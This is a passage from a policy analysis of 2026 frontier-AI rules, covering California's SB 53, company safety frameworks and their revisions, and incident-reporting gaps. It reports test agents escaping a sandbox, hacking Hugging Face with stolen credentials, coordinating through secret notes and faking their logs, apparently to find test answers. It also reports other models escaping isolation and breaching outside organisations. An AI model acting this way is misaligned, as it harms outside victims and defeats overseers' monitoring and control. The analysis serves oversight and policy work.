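In June OpenAI had asked for incident reports only about deployed models, which would have excluded incidents in testing. The change suggests that the company had learned from the summer's failures, whatever reason it gave. The new duty would still only require notice to the victim, not to the government. Lehane supported federal reporting of other serious incidents but said OpenAI was still working out which ones and on what terms.

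Reuters also reported that on the day the post appeared, Governor Newsom signed two of the four California bills OpenAI had just endorsed, SB 813 on independent assessors and AB 1405 on auditors. OpenAI's endorsements can therefore have had little influence on those two.

The table compares the two companies' requests.

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^25 FLOP with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending | The few well-resourced companies with the most capable models; no figures |
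| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, misalignment, recursive self-improvement |
| Public documents | Safety framework, system cards, risk report at least every six months, evaluator's review | Safety framework, transparency reports, CAISI's findings and the developer's response |
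| Outside testing | Independent evaluator within six months of enactment; a government agency could later take over | CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI is ready; periodic assessments by certified bodies |
| Compliance checks | Developer certifies compliance every year | Independent audit every year |
| Incidents | Report to government within 15 days | Report incidents with deployed models, no deadline given; from September, also notify organisations that a model has broken into |
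| Power to stop a release | Several options, from court action to temporary bans on new releases | None; the developer decides |

Suppose an outside tester concludes that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and the developer disagrees. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the public would read both opinions, and the company could still release the model. Under the stronger versions of Anthropic's proposal, an agency could fine the company or bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. However, OpenAI's blueprint would require the test before release, which Anthropic's framework does not clearly do.

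### What Google, Meta and Microsoft said

Google still thought it was too early for mandatory tests of models. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which Google published in late June 2026, proposed annual audits that would cover substantive safety standards only once such standards existed. Anthropic had given much the same reason for favoring disclosure in 2025. Google had apparently concluded from the same year's events that evaluation methods were still not ready.

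Google would also keep the results from the public. Auditors would send their final reports confidentially to the regulator, after the company had a chance to respond to the findings and plan corrections. It is unclear how binding the audits would be. Google's announcement of the proposal, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls them "voluntary", while the paper models its regulator on bodies that enforce binding rules. The paper also says that Google has supported state laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reporting, but does not name them.

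Mark Zuckerberg disputed the claim about danger itself. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he argued that wide access to models with strong hacking skills would make computer systems safer over time, because defenders would use them too. He said there were few precedents to show how likely a biological attack was, and that developers should adjust their strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. Someone who holds these views has little reason to accept Amodei's conclusion. But waiting for harmful examples is much riskier with biological weapons than with most products, because the first example could be a catastrophe.

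Zuckerberg accepted part of the complaint about self-assessment. He wrote that no one, including him, should alone decide how superintelligence is deployed, and that Meta would let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This check would be internal to Meta, so government would learn the results only if the company chose to share them.

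Microsoft moved closest to Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith told Nolan in July that frontier models needed assessment before release. In October he called for global rules, including an emergency brake for developers and incident reports, according to Revell's (2026) *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*. A Greek account of his BBC interview, Dnews' *Το γάλα υπόκειται σε περισσότερους κανόνες ασφαλείας από ό,τι η ΤΝ*, adds that he wanted independent government evaluators to check new AI technology and a legal duty to tell victims when a rogue agent had breached their systems. These remarks partly update Microsoft's 2023 proposals, but Smith spoke of outside evaluation to approve a product, which leaves open whether he still wants a licence.

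### Whether the arrival of risk shows that disclosure worked

A serious danger can appear after a disclosure law takes effect whether or not the law worked. Disclosure worked as intended if the required documents revealed the danger in time for legislators to respond, and failed if they gave no useful warning. The technology may also have become more dangerous, which would show little about the law.

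Amodei's text mostly supports the view that conditions changed, although he presents his call for stricter rules as the next stage of the original plan, which suggests that the earlier stage succeeded. The evidence he cites is Mythos Preview and its effect on cybersecurity. Neither he nor the framework mentions a transparency report, an incident report or a summary of internal-use risk that a company produced because the law required it.

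His remark that measures such as disclosure laws were all that seemed possible could also mean that disclosure was never enough and Anthropic asked for it because it could not get more. If so, the change in 2026 was partly political. He does write that many policymakers had become more open to action and that the public had turned against unregulated AI. When the next unclear risk appears, legislators should begin with disclosure again if uncertainty was the real obstacle, but if the obstacle was politics, they should require testing as soon as they can pass such a law.

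OpenAI's documents are more mixed. The blueprint credits the state laws with creating a consensus on which Congress can build, which is a political success but not evidence that officials learned anything. Its complaint about limited visibility is closer to an admission that disclosure had fallen short. By then, SB 53 had required summaries of internal-use risk for five months, and OpenAI still thought policymakers could not see how quickly AI was speeding up its own development.

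That gap is better evidence that the law was limited than that it didn't work. California's internal-use summaries cover catastrophic risk, and the act doesn't provide for sharing them with federal officials. OpenAI also said that nobody yet had reliable ways to measure recursive self-improvement, so a developer could have complied fully and still been unable to tell officials what they needed to know. By September, the company attributed its changed position on some bills to a jump in capabilities, which again suggests that conditions had changed.

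Both companies wanted to keep disclosure laws, and neither said the laws had failed. Because they had supported the laws, they had some reason to avoid calling them a mistake. They also had very little experience to judge by. In June 2026, New York's law had not taken effect, the governor of Illinois had not signed SB 315, and California's first annual digest of incidents was more than six months away.

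Amodei's case for a power to block releases did not depend on how well SB 53 had worked. Even if the act had worked perfectly, officials would have known more about dangerous models but would still have had no authority under it to stop one. The case for outside evaluators depends much more on how the act worked in practice, because it would be considerably weaker if developers' own documents had proved accurate and complete.

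## What the published documents told governments, and whether companies followed them

SB 53 let outsiders read how each large developer said it managed catastrophic risk and compare that with what the company did. Cal OES also received summaries that almost nobody else could read. By early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect, outsiders had begun to compare the public documents.

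### What governments could already read

Much of this material existed before the law did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with safety frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The companies had published these frameworks voluntarily. California's legislators wrote in the findings attached to SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, quotes these findings.

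The best-known developers already had frameworks before SB 53. The law could still improve what they wrote, give officials information that the public did not get, or penalize a company for departing from its own framework.

Two ratings of AI companies came out in late 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether the law improved anything. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell that year. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), relies partly on a questionnaire that companies fill in themselves. The questionnaire covers the policies that apply to most of their frontier AI staff, including protections for current full-time employees. The answers are useful, but they are the companies' own accounts of their policies.

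### The frameworks Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called it the first such plan from a major AI company. Anthropic said the document covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The framework sorts models into capability tiers for each risk and describes how the company reduces risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said much of this grew out of practices it had followed for years.

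Anthropic revised the framework three times in its first eight months. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a preprint from the Oxford Internet Institute, reproduces the changelog. In March, Anthropic revised the tiers for all four risk categories and added preliminary tiers for harmful manipulation. In June, it changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons, and in July it changed the research threshold again.

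By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework. An official reading the July version could learn that Anthropic had changed its weapons threshold the month before, but without an old copy could not tell whether the new threshold was lower or higher. This is a serious gap in a document meant to warn government about dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic could close it by reposting the earlier versions.

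OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's framework under the California law and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. It does not explain which document had met the California requirement since January. It sets out three tiers for each of three risks, and the table shows the upper two tiers.

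| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model removes obstacles that keep small groups from scaling up attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human intervention |
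| Loss of control | The model does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert, and can reliably evade detection | The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

OpenAI set no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it called an exploratory area. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so the subject probably appears because of European rules.

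Officials can learn from the tiers what OpenAI considers dangerous. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The framework also names the committees that oversee major changes.

The text is much vaguer about how OpenAI reaches a decision. OpenAI says it decides in advance which test results may indicate a new tier, but it does not publish them or list the safeguards that each tier requires. It ultimately decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Outside experts "may" take part. The public version contains no marked redactions, and OpenAI hardly needed any, because SB 53 allows the document to be this general.

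This also affects enforcement. The Attorney General could show fairly easily that OpenAI had failed to publish a change within 30 days or to review the framework within a year, but would find it much harder to show that the company had broken a promise to exercise judgement.

Security claims have a similar problem. OpenAI says it runs models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and restricts their outgoing connections by default. That summer, agents in one of its internal tests exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face. The description may well have been true, but officials could not tell from it how well the isolation worked.

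### Models that only the company uses

OpenAI's framework applies to the company's released models and "in some cases" to internal models that might get around oversight. SB 53 requires developers' frameworks to address the risks of internal use, so an official could reasonably ask which cases OpenAI leaves out.

The confidential summaries to Cal OES are meant to fill this gap, and they are the part of SB 53 most likely to have given government new information, because companies had no comparable routine for reporting internal risks to a state. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information a developer must give about internal models. A company could submit a long technical assessment or conclude in a few paragraphs that the risk is low.

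Charnock and colleagues propose questions that would make such a report more useful:

- Do models work without human steering for minutes, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the code that trains frontier models does a human expert review?
- Has the company deliberately tried to get a model to fool its monitors?
- How much of the company's computing for running models goes to internal ones?

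With those answers, an official could estimate how much a misbehaving model might do before anyone noticed. Suppose two companies both rate the risk from internal use as low, but one has an expert review every change a model makes to the training code, while the other lets models work for days and has staff check a small sample. The second company depends far more on its models behaving well, which the ratings don't show.

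Developers have reasons to keep some of this from the public. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power to internal work could reveal that a company is training something new and push competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only general figures and sending the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Cal OES already keeps its summaries confidential, so the risk of helping competitors is a weak reason for leaving details out of them.

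Companies have volunteered some facts of this kind. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used Claude Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI said its researchers had used its Codex model to monitor and debug a training run. Those statements were public, so California did not learn them through SB 53. There is no known public account of how many summaries Cal OES received or what was in them, so it is unclear how much the state learned from them.

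### How companies rewrote their frameworks

A framework is weaker evidence if the company can change it without readers noticing. Earlier studies mostly scored the documents at one point in time. Zhu compared successive versions from seven developers, splitting each version into commitments and tracing each commitment into the next version. Zhu also checked, for the eight revisions that a company had publicly explained, whether someone who read only the explanation would know that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction.

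Of 392 significant changes, the explanations did not fully describe 64%. They omitted 30% entirely and covered the other 34% only in part, typically by naming a general topic without describing what had happened to it.

Most changes also weakened the frameworks. Zhu found 306 significant changes to existing commitments across twelve revisions, and 75% of these weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies mentioned weakened commitments about as often as strengthened ones, but they were less likely to make clear that a commitment had been weakened.

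These figures are approximate. Zhu was the only person who judged the changes, and the other coders were Claude models, whose developer is one of the companies in the study. The coders often disagreed about whether an explanation was clear or only partial. Rechecking lowered the 64% figure only slightly, from 67%, but it cut the share of changes that companies had not mentioned at all from 53% to 30%. So the finding that explanations are often unclear is more reliable than any estimate of how often companies omit a change completely.

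The table gives Zhu's results for five revisions made after SB 53 took effect. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision in 2026 | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Changes not clearly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Microsoft, February | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Meta, April | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, April | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
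| xAI, June | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation found |

Meta's revision shows disclosure working roughly as its supporters wanted. Meta's old framework ruled out releasing a model it rated high risk, but under the new one Meta may release such a model if it has strong evidence that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Meta stated the change in its changelog, so an official could find a major loosening in the company's own words. Meta also added far more commitments than any other company in the table.

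Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. In its changelog, it described the change as aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code both call for a yearly review, so the legal minimum seems to have given Microsoft a reason to hold these discussions less often.

xAI dropped a numerical limit for releasing a model. Its December 2025 framework required a model to answer dishonestly less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, and the June 2026 version replaced this with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu found no public explanation for that revision or any of xAI's earlier ones. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a justification when it materially modifies its framework, so this is at least a question for the Attorney General. It is not proof of a violation, because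 the act does not define a material modification and Zhu's own test applies to single commitments, not to a framework as a whole.

Companies did not explain their changes any better after the law took effect. In the three explained revisions before 2026, 60% of the changes were unclear, compared with 67% in the five afterwards. Zhu acknowledges that eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any effect. Anthropic's revision is also a poor test because it concerned a policy that the company treats as voluntary, but the later figure is still 67% without it.

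The wording of the act helps explain this, because a company must say why it changed its framework but does not have to list what it changed. Zhu would require a list of every significant change and its direction. A marked-up copy would supply most of that with little extra work. Anthropic already publishes such copies for most revisions of its voluntary policy, though not for the largest revision.

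### Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy

The largest revision came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic publicly gave up its best-known safety commitment. Two months earlier, it had said SB 53 would ensure that developers could not abandon such commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition grew.

Under the old Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model's capabilities required stronger security than it had in place. Under the new one, it promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead.

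Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives three reasons. First, one company alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards planned for more capable models. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.

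The last reason was useful to any government planning to rely on thresholds, because if the company that built a model cannot tell whether it has crossed a threshold, an official reading the framework will not be able to tell either. But Anthropic disclosed this in a blog post about a voluntary policy, and SB 53 did not require the disclosure.

Anthropic promises less under the new policy than it did before, but it will publish information for officials and others to read more regularly. It will release a risk report every three to six months, with some redactions, and outside experts will review the reports in certain circumstances. Its "roadmap" of safety goals is public but not binding.

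Zhu counts 58 changes that the announcement did not clearly identify. For example, Anthropic removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also replaced its plans for security audits, which had included independent checks of its risk assessments and sampling of its controls, with a general statement in the compliance framework that it regularly tests its security and has it independently reviewed.

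Anthropic treats the compliance framework as its document under SB 53 and the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so dropping the pause probably broke no duty under the act. OpenAI made a similar division in May. According to OpenAI (2026), its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Both companies therefore have a legally required document and a separate policy that may promise more, but a breach of the policy is harder to punish. The act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply if a company misdescribed its practices.

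A binding document constrains a company only until the company changes it. Suppose a developer has promised not to release models above a certain threshold, and a new model crosses it. Releasing the model would break the law, but the developer could rewrite the promise, publish the new version with a justification, and then release the model lawfully. No official has to approve the change, though the law would have made the decision public.

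### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without following its own framework or changing the framework first (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk.

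The dispute was about OpenAI's promise, in its Preparedness Framework, to apply special safeguards to models with high cyber risk. The safeguards were meant to stop those models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that it did not need the safeguards, and did not claim to have put them in place. It said the commitment applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. In its judgement, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

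This defence works only if OpenAI is right on two points. The first is that its framework made autonomy a condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if the documents were ambiguous, OpenAI should have fixed the wording before the release. That is a strong point, because nobody can use a system card released with the model to learn beforehand how the company will interpret its own promise.

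The other question is whether the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. An outsider cannot settle the question from a system card, so the Attorney General would need the test results and probably an independent expert.

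The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding, penalty or enforcement action over the release has become public since.

The episode is good evidence that publication lets outsiders check a company, because the Midas Project found the apparent mismatch by reading what OpenAI had published. It is weaker evidence for the law, because OpenAI had a public Preparedness Framework and published system cards before SB 53, and a critic could have made the same comparison in 2025. The possible fine was new, and it turned a complaint about a broken promise into an allegation of lawbreaking and drew a public defence from OpenAI.

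Critics would find it harder to accuse OpenAI of violating the framework it published in May, which contains no rule that a given cyber tier triggers particular safeguards against deception or sabotage. There is no evidence that OpenAI left out such a rule because of the dispute. But a company that faces fines for breaking specific promises has an obvious reason to make fewer of them, and SB 53 does little to counter that incentive.

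### Who checks

Before California's act took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation observed that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find breaches. The group also quoted Governor Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog that finds a breach has to persuade the Attorney General to act.

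On 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. She was not accusing a particular company. Her committee had examined the bill in detail before it passed, but seven months after it took effect she still could not say whether it was working. Legislators had the same public documents as everyone else, and their first digest of incident reports was not due until January 2027, though Cal OES may have known more.

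Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack of Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. Such an investigation could obtain records that no framework contains, but it would be a response to a public scandal rather than to anything in OpenAI's required documents.

Other disclosure laws have met the same difficulty. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines the California and EU rules that require developers to describe their training data, and judges the enforcement weak. A developer may rationally decide not to comply, because admitting what it trained on could expose it to copyright and privacy claims worse than the penalty for not disclosing. Developers are probably less tempted to withhold a framework under SB 53, since its absence would be conspicuous. Writing a vague one is safer for the company, and the act sets no standard of detail that the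 Attorney General could enforce. In November, Ziosi and her co-authors still listed the level of detail frameworks should have among the choices California had to make.

The European Union gives its regulator, the AI Office, more information. The office receives each signatory's full framework and every update, with a changelog that must state how and why the text changed. Zhu points out that the office could therefore measure unexplained changes for every signatory without a new law.

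The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for these models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and other information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had begun after that date, the Commission could have asked for OpenAI's autonomy tests and, if the answer was inadequate, examined the model. SB 53 gave Cal OES no such power. But the documents that European officials receive are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the AI Office has checked them or how much it has learned from them.

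## Whether incident reporting caught the failures of 2026

Under SB 53, developers publish documents describing how they plan to manage risk. They must also report incidents when those plans fail, so California should learn things that a company would prefer to keep quiet. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, in one of the first known cases of AI agents attacking another company on their own. State officials later said that OpenAI had not been required to report the attack.

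### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To get an accurate measurement, it switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox to keep them off the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. The models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. They seem to have been looking for the answers to the test.

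Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left each other secret notes, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

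OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. This is a problem for any reporting law, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI had some earlier warning, having detected irregular activity in May.

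### What SB 53 counts as an incident

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

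There is no sign that the Hugging Face attack injured anyone, so the act's clauses on model weights and loss of control do not apply. The attack also fell far short of the act's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The loss-of-control clause shows the gap most clearly because it covers only incidents that cause death or injury. OpenAI's agents spent days attacking another company without OpenAI's knowledge, which is loss of control in any ordinary sense. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that legislators added the death-or-injury condition in late amendments. Without it, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack.

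The clause on deception is harder to apply. Faking activity logs looks like a deceptive technique, and it could have helped the agents avoid OpenAI's monitoring. The clause has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit that deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exception applies only to this clause, although KQED reported that the law as a whole expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

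An earlier case shows how the exception might work. In April, according to KQED, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped from an isolated system after a researcher dared it to get out and send a message. It then reached the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. There would be a good case for applying the exception to any deception involved in the escape itself, but a weaker case for applying it to deception in what the model did afterwards.

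OpenAI's better defence is that the attack did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The company could argue that access to five datasets is weak evidence about the chance of mass casualties. A critic could reply that hundreds of agents worked together to attack an outside company and hid some of their activity, and that a catastrophic cyberattack might need those abilities. The act does not specify how large the increase in risk must be or who should measure it.

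### The testimony of 10 August

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. An agency spokesperson later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That is a fair description of the law and a sensible limit. If criminals stole OpenAI's payroll records, a report would be of little use to an office concerned with catastrophic risk. But here the attacker was the developer's own system, acting against its instructions, which is much closer to the loss of control that worried the act's drafters.

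Snow also testified more than two weeks before outside investigators published their findings, so the public did not yet have their full account of how the agents had behaved. Cal OES had to judge the breach without a report from OpenAI. The developer decides first whether its own incident qualifies, and if it decides the incident does not, the agency may never see the facts it would need to disagree.

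At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the act's thresholds when the act passed. If so, legislators had written a duty that applied only to failures worse than any they knew of. Three of the four clauses also apply only after harm has happened. Both limits fit badly with the act's findings, in which the legislature wrote that reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks".

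Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. He is probably right, because the bill's list of safety incidents included a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but the bill did not require that anyone be injured.

### The European definition

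The EU AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

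The European list is wider than SB 53 in most respects. A single death can qualify however it came about, whereas California requires a link to stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophe. Property damage can qualify at far below $1 billion. But the European list has no equivalent of California's clause on deception, the only one of SB 53's four clauses that does not require actual harm.

The Hugging Face breach does not clearly match anything on the list. It caused no deaths, and a platform for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure. The breach might have infringed Europeans' rights if the five datasets contained their personal data.

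The EU Code of Practice fits the case better, because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers cyberattacks. OpenAI is a signatory, and the five days start when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so OpenAI's report would have been due by about 25 July. The deadline may not have applied, however, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and at least one of the models in the attack had not been released.

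OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September by Zaheed Kara. It is unclear whether the company thought the law required this. If it did, this is the best example from 2026 of a reporting duty bringing a major failure to a regulator's attention. The authorities probably already knew about the breach, since Hugging Face had announced it on 16 July, but the notice may have contained details that the public never saw.

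### Who revealed the other failures

In July KQED observed that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had gone rogue at companies that did not disclose it. More cases came out over the following months. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes breaches that dated back to April and happened during misconfigured evaluations. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

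The table covers these cases and three others. Any delays it lists are measured from the incident, but a legal deadline would normally run from when the developer discovered it, which could be much later.

| Incident | Who made it public | Delay | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July | Three days after the attack ended; eight days for OpenAI's role | SB 53: no, according to Cal OES. EU: possibly; OpenAI notified the authorities |
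| An OpenAI pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub | OpenAI, 20 July | Unknown | SB 53: probably not |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations, from April | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to about three months or more | SB 53: no. EU: unclear |
| A Meta system gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation | Meta, after OpenAI's July announcement | Unknown | SB 53: no. EU: unclear |
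| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, May | Reuters, 4 September | More than three months | SB 53: no. EU: unclear |
| OpenAI agents probed US government websites, summer | OpenAI, by 25 September | Weeks or months | SB 53: probably not |

As GovAI points out, the public learned of these and similar incidents from independent research, government evaluators, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and AI firms' own announcements. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for publishing embarrassing failures that California did not require them to report. But the hijacking of the German website, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, stayed secret until journalists found it.

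California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27. If those figures are right, the public didn't know about more than 50 of the incidents, and the state learned of them by investigating. The figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and some of the incidents may have been trivial.

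According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. That may be a fair complaint about singling out one company, and it also suggests that other developers have had incidents that neither the public nor the state has heard about.

### Anthropic's definition and the same breach

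The definition that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, a few weeks before the attack, keeps the injury condition for loss of control. Its clause on deception is almost the same as SB 53's, including the exception for evaluations. The Hugging Face breach would therefore have been reportable only if the deception clause applied, which is uncertain for three reasons:

- The agents may have faked their logs to mislead OpenAI's monitors, or to mislead the system that scored the test. Only deception that subverted OpenAI's own controls or monitoring would count.
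- OpenAI could argue that a test of hacking, with the safety filters off, was bound to elicit some deception, so the exception should apply.
- The deception would have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which is as vague here as in SB 53.

Anthropic's deadline has a better starting point than SB 53's, which runs only from the discovery of an incident. Anthropic's 15 days would also begin when a developer discovered facts that would give it a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A company that did not follow up on warning signs would be in a weaker position under this wording, though it is unclear whether the irregular activity OpenAI detected in May would have been enough to start the 15 days.

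The definition would probably have missed Anthropic's own breaches too. It is reasonable for someone mainly concerned with stolen models and catastrophes, but most of the failures that became public that summer were break-ins that hurt nobody.

### Proposals to widen the duty

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for laws requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The proposal would require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

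OpenAI's new definition would make more difference than the extension to earlier stages. The Hugging Face breach went unreported mainly because it injured nobody, and the new definition does not require an injury. SB 53 already does not generally exempt models under evaluation, and Cal OES's form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The extension would matter for a model partway through training, which may not yet have used enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

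In September, Lehane requested prompt written notice to victims. Such notice would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which already knew about the attack, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility a day after making the connection. It would help a victim that had not noticed a break-in or could not tell who was behind it. OpenAI did not say how soon victims should be notified.

GovAI would go much further. Its seven recommendations are that governments should:

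1. require reports of near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection for early and candid reports;
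7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Several of these match problems in the Hugging Face case. Four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably to blame, and better tracing could have shortened that delay. The agents had falsified some of their logs, so investigators needed records that the agents could not alter. OpenAI set limits on the outside investigators' work, and no European or Californian rule required an independent investigation.

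The table compares how the existing law and the three proposals would treat four events. OpenAI also supports federal reports of other serious incidents but has not settled which ones.

| Event | SB 53 | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, August and September 2026 | GovAI, September 2026 |
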